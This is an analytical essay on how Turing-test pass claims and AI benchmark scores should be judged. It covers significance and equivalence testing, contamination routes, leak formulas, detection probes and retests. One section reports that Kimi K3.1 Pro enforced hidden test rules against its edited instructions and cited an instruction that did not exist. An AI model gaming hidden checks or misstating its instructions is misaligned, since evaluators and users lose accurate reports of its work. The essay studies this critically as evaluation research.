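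Much of the public argument was about the chatbot posing as a boy. In HuffPost's *Don't Believe The So-Called Turing Test Breakthrough*, Warwick replies that Turing never required the machine to pose as an adult or a native speaker. The article responds by asking why nobody builds a chatbot that pretends to be three and speaks only baby talk. Warwick seems right about the rules, since Copeland himself notes that Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks". But the baby-talk example shows that a pass reveals less about the machine when the interrogator can expect less of the character.

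Some critics rejected the idea of a percentage altogether. *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* argues that a machine really passes only if it can converse like a pen-pal for a lifetime, and cites Turing's remark that a Gallup poll would be absurd. But Turing was rejecting a survey of how people use the words "machine" and "think". His own criterion relies on counting verdicts, since it compares how often interrogators go wrong in two versions of the game. One can still ask for a much longer test, but that quotation doesn't support the demand.

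### Why fewer games make a pass easier

More recent researchers have mostly replaced the 30% pass mark with chance. In Finland, Segersven and Henttonen announced before their experiment that the model would pass if interrogators' accuracy "did not differ significantly from chance". Accuracy differs significantly from chance if there is less than a 5% probability that guessing would produce a result at least that far from 50%. Statisticians use this threshold to stop researchers from announcing a difference that luck could explain. Using it as a pass mark makes it easier to claim that a model passed, because in a small experiment luck could explain even a large difference from 50%.

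| Games | Most correct verdicts that still count as "not significantly different from chance" |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8 (80%) |
| 36 | 24 (67%) |
| 100 | 60 (60%) |
| 1,000 | 531 (53%) |

Goostman would also have passed under this rule if its 30 verdicts had been forced choices between two witnesses. Guessing would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 20 about one time in ten, so the result would not have been significantly different from chance. If it had fooled 20 of 60 interrogators, the same rate, it would have failed, because guessing would produce a split at least that uneven only about one time in a hundred.

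Similarly, in the San Diego study, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of its 76 games against Prolific participants (42%), which Jones and Bergen found was not significantly below chance. The same win rate over twice as many games would have been significantly below chance. They sensibly don't call this a pass, because the model clearly failed with the students.

In the Finnish test, 17 interrogators were right and 16 were wrong, excluding three who were undecided. Their accuracy was 52%, with a 95% interval of about 34% to 69%, so interrogators like them may still be able to spot the machine two times in three. An experiment with 33 verdicts would fail to detect that much ability more than half the time. The result rules out accuracy as high as in the New Zealand test, where 36 of 37 interrogators were right, but it can't establish that Finnish interrogators do no better than guessing.

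Temtsin and colleagues, who are sceptical of these claims, make the same kind of inference. Interrogators in their man-and-woman games were right 43% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance, so the researchers suggest that future experimenters could save effort by using 50% as the benchmark. But with 37 games, the true figure could be anywhere from about 27% to 59%, so a 50% benchmark might make the test considerably easier or harder than the one Turing described.

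This objection doesn't apply to GPT-4.5 with the persona, because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups of participants, and a small sample makes a significant result harder to obtain. Jones and Bergen say they know of no one who has proposed that a model must beat real people to pass. They added this requirement partly because it gives a firmer statistical test.

If interrogators pick the machine as the human 73% of the time, they are not treating the two witnesses as indistinguishable, and anyone who knew about the pattern could be right 73% of the time by reversing their verdicts. Jones and Bergen reply that two real people would also differ in how human they seem. That seems a fair answer if the question is whether the machine can pass for a person, but less convincing if it is whether the machine's conversation is the same as a person's.

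### Checking the interrogators and setting a margin

A result near 50% might mean that the machine is very convincing or that the interrogators weren't trying. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA to separate these explanations. Inattentive interrogators would have picked ELIZA as the human about half the time, but its win rate was significantly below chance in both groups. So the interrogators could tell a human from a machine when the difference was large enough.

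The Finnish test had no such check, and Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that their overall accuracy figure can't separate skilful imitation from poor judging. But ELIZA is a crude check. Interrogators who can tell ELIZA from a human 77% of the time may or may not have a slight ability to spot a modern model, and a small experiment would not detect a slight ability, however hard they tried.

An equivalence test accounts for the size of the experiment. Before collecting data, researchers decide how far accuracy can be from 50% and still count as no real difference, say 10 percentage points. They then claim a pass only if the results rule out accuracy of 40% or less and of 60% or more, which means the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely between those limits. Too few games leave the interval too wide for the machine to pass.

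Suppose that interrogators really are guessing, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of showing it (the test's power). The number of games they need is roughly

(1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.10²,

or 215 after rounding up. The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly ruling out either limit to 5%, the 1.282 comes from the 80% power, and 0.25 is the variance of a single coin-toss verdict. Halving the margin to 5 points would take about four times as many games. With the 33 decided verdicts from Finland, the interval extends about 14 points each way, so no result could have passed.

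GPT-4.5 with the persona would fail this test because interrogators were right only 27% of the time, far below the 40% lower limit. For most purposes, it makes more sense to drop that limit and ask only whether the results rule out that interrogators are good at spotting the machine. LLaMa does well by that standard in the fifteen-minute games. Its win rate wasn't significantly above half, but interrogators were right in only 67 of 151 games, and the upper end of the 95% interval for their accuracy is about 52%.

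These calculations assume that games are independent, but several verdicts from one person are not. If each interrogator plays four games and the correlation between their verdicts is 0.2, the number of games needed rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2, from 215 to 344. The San Diego design avoided most of this problem for GPT-4.5 with the persona, since no interrogator faced that version more than once. But the same people served repeatedly as human witnesses, so one unconvincing person could have accounted for several of the machine's wins.

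### A bet with the terms fixed in advance

People also change the criteria for passing after seeing results. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that began in 1991, originally offered its grand prize for passing a two-party Turing test. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the organisers later required a robot body too, partly because chatbots were getting better at the test without showing any capacity for thought.

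The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to prevent this kind of dispute when they bet in 2002 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor predicted that none would. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The terms, in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), call for three interrogators, one computer and three human competitors whom the interrogators don't know. Each interrogator questions each of the four for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews.

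To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three interrogators that it is human. The interrogators also rank the computer and the three people from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the people. A committee with one member from each side and one neutral member settles the details.

Interrogators can probe far more in two hours than in five minutes, and two opponents agreed on the terms before either knew the result. But the test uses only three interrogators. If all three guessed by tossing coins, the computer would fool at least two of them half the time, and a machine that fools 30% of interrogators would do so about 22% of the time. The ranking makes a lucky pass less likely. Each session also includes at least three trials, but the published rules don't specify how to combine them. The rules also allow extra sessions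 before 2029, each of which would give the computer another chance to pass.

In 2014, Kurzweil posted a transcript of his own conversation with Goostman and found it lacking. He did not claim victory, although he could have, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims before a program really passed.

### Humanlike conversation or intelligence?

Turing's argument for taking a pass seriously starts from the fact that nobody can observe another person's thinking directly. Instead, we follow what he calls the "polite convention that everyone thinks". Anyone who doesn't extend this convention to a machine that answers just as well needs a further reason. In Turing's example, an oral examination about a sonnet, the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. Repeated follow-up questions like this should soon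 expose a witness who has merely learned the answers by rote.

A common objection is that people see intelligence where there is none, as many did with ELIZA. Gonçalves replies that Turing knew this. In 1948 Turing wrote that our readiness to call something intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. Gonçalves thinks Turing wanted average interrogators because experts make the opposite mistake and stop calling a machine intelligent once they can explain how it works.

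On this reading, Turing also excluded programs engineered specifically to pass, which rules out ELIZA and presumably Goostman. This is a problem for modern models too, since a persona prompt is a kind of coaching for the test. Gonçalves nevertheless accepts that language models can pass, and treats their success as a scientific discovery that a machine can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. Few people would have said beforehand that a machine could do this without intelligence.

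Warwick and Shah, the organisers who announced Goostman's pass, are among the firmest in holding that the Turing test never was a test of human-level intelligence and that a pass shows only an ability to communicate. They were answering critics such as Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, who had argued that Goostman could not have passed because human-level AI was still a long way off. His argument works only if passing requires human-level intelligence, which is the point in dispute.

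Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, and their results support this. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, although it was far more capable. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making the model more intelligent, though Jones and Bergen don't think that superficial tricks alone explain its success. Segersven and Henttonen prefer to say that a pass shows credible membership of a particular social group. They mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear.

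Failing the test is also weak evidence that a machine can't think. Turing admitted that a machine might think very differently from a person, and a machine that does arithmetic quickly and perfectly has to hide this ability to pass. How much a pass shows depends mostly on the questions. Turing's argument relies on interrogators who probe for understanding, as in the sonnet example, but few of the San Diego interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning. GPT-4.5's 73% is therefore strong evidence that it can make small talk like a person, but much weaker evidence that it would pass Turing's kind of oral examination.

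## Test questions in the training data

Unlike the questions an interrogator makes up during a Turing test, benchmark questions stay the same for every model, often for years, and anyone can download most of them. This makes contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data, hard to avoid.

### How the questions get in

The simplest way for test questions to enter the training data is through the test file itself. Researchers post benchmarks online for others to use, and the programs that gather web text for pre-training copy those files along with everything else. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report states that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, accidentally got into the training data, so OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its results.

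Test questions also reach training data through sources other than the benchmark file itself. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, point to blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions, which often keep a problem's structure but change its surface details.

A benchmark's solutions can be public before the benchmark exists. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks, each based on a problem reported in a public software project, and the official solution to each is the fix that the project's programmers published. An AI developer that trains on public code will therefore include solutions in its training data unless it filters them out. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026, partly for this reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes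 a task whose tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter. It could have learned this from the project's release notes, even if the benchmark was not in its training data.

Paraphrased and translated test questions are harder to keep out of training data than exact copies, because filters that look for matching text miss them. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded and translated test questions. The model scored about as well as GPT-4 on several benchmarks, although GPT-4 was far more capable.

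The last route is post-training, for which developers assemble large sets of questions and model answers. Some of these sets include benchmark questions or close copies, whether by accident or on purpose. Post-training data is tiny compared with pre-training data, so OpenAI thought it unlikely to contain any particular exam question and did not check it for GPT-4. But developers train the model on this data last, and often repeat it several times.

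### Practising for the test

A developer can also raise a score by training on material that resembles the test questions but doesn't include them. OpenAI did this openly with GPT-4, adding to its training data some of the practice questions that come with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K (a set of school word problems).

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, insist that this kind of tuning is not cheating, but it does make comparisons misleading. They tested dozens of openly available models on GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and found that newer models beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. When they gave every model the same extra practice on similar questions before testing it, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. Much of the apparent progress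 had come from practice for these kinds of test.

Tuning and contamination can produce equally high scores, but those scores support different conclusions. A student who has worked through ten years of past exam papers can answer a new one, unlike a student who has memorised a single paper, but may struggle with the same material in an unfamiliar form. Giving every model the same practice makes comparisons between tuned models fairer, but it doesn't correct for leaked answers.

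### How much a leak can add

Suppose that a share c of a benchmark's questions has leaked. The model gets a share m of the leaked questions right and a share a of the others. Then

score = c·m + (1 − c)·a.

If 30% of the questions have leaked into the training data and the model gets 95% of those and 60% of the rest right, its score is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60, or 70.5%. It would score 60% on unfamiliar questions, so the leak adds 10.5 points. In general, the leak adds c(m − a), where c is the fraction of questions that leaked, m is the model's accuracy on those questions, and a is its accuracy on the rest.

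A leak therefore raises scores less on an easy test. A model that gets 95% of unfamiliar questions right could gain only 1.5 points from the same 30% leak, even if it answered every leaked question correctly. On a hard test where it would otherwise score 20%, it could gain 24 points.

The formula can be inaccurate on real data because it uses a to estimate how the model would have done on the leaked questions if it had never seen them. Famous textbook problems are more likely to have leaked, and they may also be easier than the rest. In that case, m would exceed a even if the model remembered nothing.

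Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately adding benchmark questions to one model's training data and training a second model without them. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Leak* with several small models, including one from Mistral. They mixed benchmark questions into ordinary post-training data, repeating each one three times, and trained the comparison model on the same number of examples with no benchmark questions. Their two benchmarks were MMLU and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

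| What the Mistral model had trained on | TruthfulQA, without and with planting | MMLU, without and with planting |
|---|---|---|
| The test questions themselves | 28.7% → 97.6% | 45.1% → 89.2% |
| The test questions in other words | 24.9% → 97.1% | 43.4% → 87.5% |
| Different questions from the same benchmark | 26.9% → 86.1% | 40.6% → 47.5% |

Rewording the questions made almost no difference, so a filter that removes only exact copies would have prevented very little of this inflation. The bottom row is closer to tuning, since the model never saw the test questions. The model gained only 7 points on MMLU, where practice in one subject does little for the other 56, but 59 points on TruthfulQA. The tempting answer to many TruthfulQA questions is a popular myth, and a model can probably learn to avoid such answers without learning many facts.

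These gains are near the upper limit of what a leak can do, because the questions appeared three times, at the end of training. Models can forget questions that appear early in pre-training. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt and colleagues (2024) planted questions in the pre-training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, repeating some as many as 144 times. When the amount of training text was modest for the size of the model, even a few repetitions raised scores. With more than five times as much text, the models could forget even questions they had seen 144 times.

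"Modest" here is relative to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Many current models train on far more. IronLLM, a small model from the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, has 654 million parameters and trained on 6.2 trillion tokens, nearly 500 times the rule of thumb. But forgetting doesn't protect against test questions that a model sees near the end of training, and developers tend to save their mathematics, code and question-and-answer material for the final stages.

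### Searching the training text

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for the test questions. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, took three random 50-character strings from each exam question, and flagged the question if any of them appeared in the pre-training data. It then scored each exam with and without the flagged questions and reported the lower result. The search flagged none of the bar exam questions, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect on GPT-4's exam results overall.

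This method misses reworded questions, and changing a name or number can be enough to break a 50-character match. It can also flag questions that were not in the training data. A history question that quotes the Declaration of Independence will match thousands of web pages, even if none of them contains the question.

Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, so some search the web instead. Reddy and Karmakar took 513 MMLU questions and flagged any question for which the top five search results contained enough of its wording along with the correct answer. The 13.8% they flagged were easy to find online in 2026, but this doesn't show whether a given model trained on those pages. Their estimate that contamination added about four points to MMLU scores deserves little weight, since they calculated it by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and then by a fixed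 0.4, without measuring any gain.

### Testing a model's memory

Other methods check the model's output for traces of the test, for example by showing the model the first part of a question and asking it to continue. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on MATH-500, a popular set of 500 competition-style problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the partial problems. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%.

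Wu and colleagues also tested the Qwen model on similar problems that came out after it did, because a good mathematics model might guess where a problem is heading. On those, its word-for-word completions fell to zero and its correct answers to 2%. That difference is hard to explain except by memory of MATH-500.

The finding cast doubt on reports from several groups that Qwen models got better at mathematics when researchers rewarded them at random during post-training, or even for wrong answers. Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and repeated the training. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement. In the earlier studies, almost any extra training probably helped the models reproduce answers they had already learned.

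Asking a model to complete a partially shown test question can fail to detect that the question was in its training data, because the model may have memorized the answer without being able to reproduce the question. Chatbots are also harder to test this way, because post-training can teach them to comment on the fragment or decline to complete it.

To check whether models had seen multiple-choice test questions in training, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, hid one of the wrong options in each question and asked the model to fill it in. Knowing the subject is enough to find the right answer, but it shouldn't help much with the exact wording of a wrong option, because many wrong options are possible. On MMLU, ChatGPT reproduced the missing option exactly in 52% of cases and GPT-4 in 57%.

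A model can still guess some wrong options without having seen the question. If three options read 10, 20 and 30, the fourth is probably 40. The probe becomes much less reliable when testers loosen its criteria. Reddy and Karmakar used it on six models and reported that 72.5% of their MMLU questions triggered "memorization signals", five times the share they had found by searching the web. But they counted a question if the model got half the words of the missing option, or if it could supply one missing word from the question itself. Pre-training teaches models to supply missing words, whether or not the test was in the training data. On average, the models reproduced the missing option word for word on only 14% of questions.

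One of the six results, for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, looks like a technical fault. R1 never reproduced an option or a missing word exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches, which Reddy and Karmakar interpret as an unusual kind of distributed memory. R1 also got only 29% of ordinary four-option questions right in their tests, barely better than guessing, while its sister model DeepSeek-V3 got 68%. A program that parsed R1's long answers incorrectly would explain both oddities.

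*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) describes a way to detect whether a model was trained on a benchmark and to calculate the probability of a false alarm. The order of the questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file has no reason to favour the published order. The test compares how probable the model considers the whole file in its published order and in many random orders. If the published order is more probable than all of 99 shuffled versions, the chance of that happening with a model that has never seen the file is one in 100.

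In experiments with files planted in the training data, the method detected those that appeared ten or more times but missed those that appeared once. When Oren and colleagues applied it to several well-known open models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination. The test works only if the owner reveals the model's probabilities, which many companies don't do. It can also raise a false alarm if the published order is not arbitrary, for instance if the questions run from easy to hard. It cannot detect questions that appeared one at a time on scattered web pages.

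OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe other models for knowledge of SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5 was given the details of each task, including the official fix, and could question another model for up to 15 turns, trying different approaches to draw out details it had not revealed itself. A separate model judged the responses. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the official fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases.

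The questioner's hints can give the answer away. In the published example for GPT-5.2, the hint was that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. The model replied with the exact fix, which makes the function stop early if either the username or the password is missing. A competent programmer could have guessed most of that from the hint. The Gemini example is much stronger evidence that the model had seen the task in training. The model received only the task's identification number and wrote both the faulty line of code and its replacement. OpenAI published examples without a count, so they don't provide a value for c.

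### Letting a model run on

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues reported the most thorough evidence so far of whole test files in training data. They studied base models, which have been through pre-training but not post-training. To test a base model, evaluators usually show it a few solved examples followed by a new question. After answering, the model tends to continue the pattern with another question, so evaluators normally cut it off. Qin and colleagues let the models continue and compared what they wrote with the rest of the test.

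Some of the seemingly invented questions were real test questions, and neither they nor their solutions were in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered a problem from the programming benchmark HumanEval and then wrote out the next four problems in order, with their official solutions. It also reproduced the original's misspelling "examble". On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, it answered one question and then produced 15 more, 14 of which exactly matched questions in the test.

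Qin and colleagues counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any options and the correct answer. By that standard, ERNIE leaked 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of OpenBookQA, 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA-Main, a larger version of the hard science test GPQA-Diamond. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base leaked 73.8% of HumanEval but little else. The base models from DeepSeek and Tencent leaked less than 10% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA or GPQA-Main.

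The method rarely flags a leak wrongly, since a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long question and its misspellings by chance. The exception is WinoGrande, a test made of paired sentences that differ by one word. A model given one sentence of a pair can easily write the other, and the method flagged between 12% and 15% of the test as leaked for each of the four models. Qin and colleagues say that these matches are not evidence of a leak.

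Missed leaks are a bigger concern. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, ERNIE reproduced the full description of 25% of the tasks when each run stopped after 256 tokens. On MBPP+, which reuses questions from MBPP, the share was 45% with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Longer runs would probably have exposed more leaks, so a result of zero doesn't show that a model's training data was clean.

### What the leaked answers were worth

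Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's scores, marking every leaked question wrong, and called the result an Anti-Hack score. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four models. The last column below is calculated from their published figures but excludes the leaked questions instead of marking them wrong.

| Base model | Average score | Leaked questions marked wrong | Leaked questions left out (approximate) |
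|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.2 | 68.6 | 84.2 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 77.9 |

Leaving out the leaked questions lowers ERNIE's score by only about one point and keeps it in first place. The two methods give such different results because marking a leaked question wrong assumes that the model could not have answered it without the leak, which is usually false for an easy question.

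On GSM8K, the clearest case, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2% when every leaked question counts as wrong. But only 19.9% of the questions were not found to be leaked, so the highest possible score was 19.9%. ERNIE answered about 86% of those remaining questions correctly. If it would also have scored 86% on the leaked questions without having seen them, the leak added about 5 points to its original score, and the other 69 points of the fall come from counting leaked questions as wrong.

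| Benchmark | Found leaked | ERNIE's score | Leaked marked wrong | Correct among the rest | Scores of the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% | 72% to 85% |
| GPQA-Main | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | about 50% | 48% to 51% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% | 88% to 96% |
| MBPP | 9.2% | 92.6% | 83.6% | about 92% | 72% to 77% |

The largest real inflation in the table is probably on GPQA-Main. ERNIE appeared to lead the next-best model by eight points, but on the questions not found to be leaked it scored about 50%, like the others. Its lead seems to come entirely from questions it could recite. This fits the formula, since leaks can raise scores most on hard tests.

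Leaving out the leaked questions is a flawed fix because it treats the rest as unfamiliar. If a model can recite 80% of GSM8K in order, its training data very likely contained the whole file, and the remaining 20% are questions it saw but couldn't reproduce perfectly. Its 86% score on those may therefore be inflated too. ERNIE's 92% on the supposedly clean MBPP questions gives some reason for suspicion, because it is far above any other model's score. ERNIE may be better at programming, or it may remember many more of the answers than the short runs revealed.

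So neither calculation gives ERNIE's true level. Qin and colleagues call their score conservative, and it is a lower bound because it gives no credit for any question known to have leaked. But it is much too harsh as a measure of inflation. It even penalises models for the WinoGrande matches, which account for more than a third of the average points lost by the DeepSeek and Tencent models.

### Leaks that changed little

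Several other checks have found contamination that didn't inflate scores much. MiMo could recite nearly three quarters of HumanEval, but it solved about 98% of the problems it didn't recite, so leaving out the leaked ones hardly changes its score. The Tencent model's training data contained 5% of GSM8K, and the model did no better on those questions than on the rest.

Before publishing IronLLM's results, its developers at Xpeng searched for overlap between the test questions and the training data (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026, *IronLLM*). They looked for passages with a similar meaning as well as matching text, which should catch some of the rewordings that a plain search misses. They then removed the overlapping questions and tested the model again. On most benchmarks the score moved by no more than 2.5 points, and on several it rose slightly. Given how much text this small model trained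 on, it may well have forgotten most of the test questions in its training data.

A developer benefits from finding few leaked questions in its model's training data, and both this check and OpenAI's depend on how well the search found them. If the search misses half the leaked questions, those questions stay in the "clean" version of the test and raise its score, so the comparison makes the leak look harmless. Even if 2.5 points is the true shift, it can matter in a close ranking. In Xpeng's own comparison on MMLU, IronLLM's base version is only 1.2 points ahead of a rival from Alibaba.

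### Rules from a hidden test

Leaks can involve more than questions and answers. Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can carry out multi-step jobs on a computer by typing commands. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, each task consists of an instruction, a computer environment, and a test script that checks the result. The model is supposed to work from the instruction without seeing the script.

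In *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) found that one model seemed to know what some of the scripts check. According to Qin and colleagues, in 23.3% of its attempts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did so. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, the newer model went on applying the old rule. This is the strongest part of the evidence, because a model that had merely made a sensible guess should have dropped it once the task said otherwise.

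*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so the knowledge probably came from post-training. The script did not have to appear in the training text. If a developer rewards a model whenever its work passes a test, the model can learn the test's unstated rules by trial and error, and searching the training text would not reveal that kind of leak. It is unknown whether this happened at Moonshot.

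Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. When the models solved 63 tasks in the ordinary way, the newer model, K3.1 Pro, wrote out an apparent hidden rule on nine and the older K3 did so on one. The researchers also tried a more leading method, writing the start of each model's reasoning so that it would list the instructions it had received. With this method, K3.1 Pro listed hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on six.

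An automatic judge identified these cases, and some may be good guesses. On a task asking for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, K3.1 Pro listed the exact soprano, alto, tenor and bass ranges that the hidden test checks. Music textbooks give standard ranges for those voices, so a model that knows the textbooks could come close without a leak. The older model's six cases may roughly indicate how often the leading method produces such guesses.

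A case from ordinary problem-solving is harder to dismiss. While analysing a measurement of radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction, cited an instruction against it, and left it out despite doubts about the physics. No such instruction existed, and the answer fell within the range the hidden test accepts.

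## Scores on new and altered questions

Outsiders can't search Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, and few models reproduce test questions as readily as ERNIE did. But testers can test any model on questions written after its training ended, or on old questions altered so that a memorized answer no longer fits, for instance by changing the numbers, the options or the requirements. If memorization raised the old score, the new one should be lower.

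It may also be lower because the new questions are harder. Leaving luck aside,

drop in score = inflation of the old score + effect of harder questions.

The retest gives only the total. Most arguments about retests are over how to split it.

### Before and after the cutoff

The most lopsided result of this kind comes from the programmer Horace He, who tested GPT-4 on easy problems from the programming site Codeforces. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports that the model solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Most of GPT-4's training data dates from before September 2021, its training cutoff. If the two groups of problems had been equally hard for GPT-4, a split that extreme would happen by chance about once in 90,000 tries.

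Narayanan and Kapoor then tested GPT-4 on easy problems from different parts of 2021. It regularly solved those published before September 5 and none of those published after September 12. This is better evidence than the ten-to-nothing score because rising difficulty is unlikely to explain it. Contests may well have become harder over the years, but probably not within a single week, in the same month that GPT-4's training data ended. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, mention later comparisons across training cutoffs that also found inflated scores in both code and mathematics.

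Newer models can solve programming problems they have not seen. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a gold-medal performance by a Google DeepMind system at the 2025 World Finals of the ICPC, a university contest that sets new problems every year.

Most exams come out once a year, so a tester can't compare exams written a week apart and needs another measure of difficulty. *MathArena* (Balunović et al., 2025), a project that tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place, compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams of the AIME, an American school competition with 30 questions a year. It used the human contestants' results to measure how the two years differed in difficulty, and so to estimate roughly what a model with a given score on the 2025 exam should have scored on the 2024 one. Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher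 than expected on the 2024 exam, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored nearly 60 points higher.

For a model that gets 60% right, the standard error of its score on a 30-question exam is about nine points, and the standard error of the difference between two such exams is nearly 13, so a 15-point excess in one model could be luck. Finding that excess in most models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all tested on the same 60 questions, and a few 2024 problems that happen to suit language models would raise all their scores. The 60-point excess is far too large for either explanation. MathArena also found that the strongest models did well on the new exams, so a model could have an inflated score on the old questions and still be good at mathematics.

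### A second exam of the same difficulty

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tried to control for difficulty by building a new test as hard as GSM8K, the set of school word problems that ERNIE could largely recite. The researchers, who worked at Scale AI, had people write 2,108 new problems in the same style without help from any language model. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. They also dropped problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with big numbers. The remaining 1,205 problems became GSM1k.

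The researchers checked in several ways whether the new test matched the old one. Nineteen people looked at sets of five problems, four old and one new, and picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 old ones and 4.36 new ones. This is a coarse measure with so few people and problems, but it gives no sign that the new test was harder. The researchers also ran GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, and found little difference between the tests. That is the right kind of control, but models this old solve so few word problems that a difference would be hard to detect.

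The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k in almost every size and version, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. For a model that gets about 70% right, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is about 1.8 points, so a drop of 8 points is real, but a drop of 2 or 3 could be chance. Some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k, which fits the human results and suggests that GSM1k was a little easier. If so, the inflation is slightly larger than the measured drops.

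A drop in score doesn't show what caused the inflation, so Zhang, Da and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops (the squared rank correlation was 0.36). This suggests that memory of the questions is one cause, though other causes could account for much of the inflation.

A model with an inflated score can still be capable. Microsoft's Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many problems as Llama2-70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. A model whose score doesn't drop may also have seen the old test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop, and the researchers doubted that the company had kept the test out of the training data for that model alone. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model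 learns to do the arithmetic whether or not it has seen the answers. In the earlier formula for leaks, this means that m and a had both come close to 100%.

GSM1k also cannot detect inflation that comes from training on one style of question. Its problems were designed to resemble GSM8K's, and people could hardly tell them apart, so a model tuned on thousands of similar word problems would do well on both. A close copy of a test can expose remembered answers, but a test that looks different is needed to show whether the skill extends beyond that style of question.

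### Changing the numbers

Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. This produced 5,000 questions, or 50 versions of the same 100-question test. Every version of a question required the same reasoning, so a model that understood the original should have solved the variants too.

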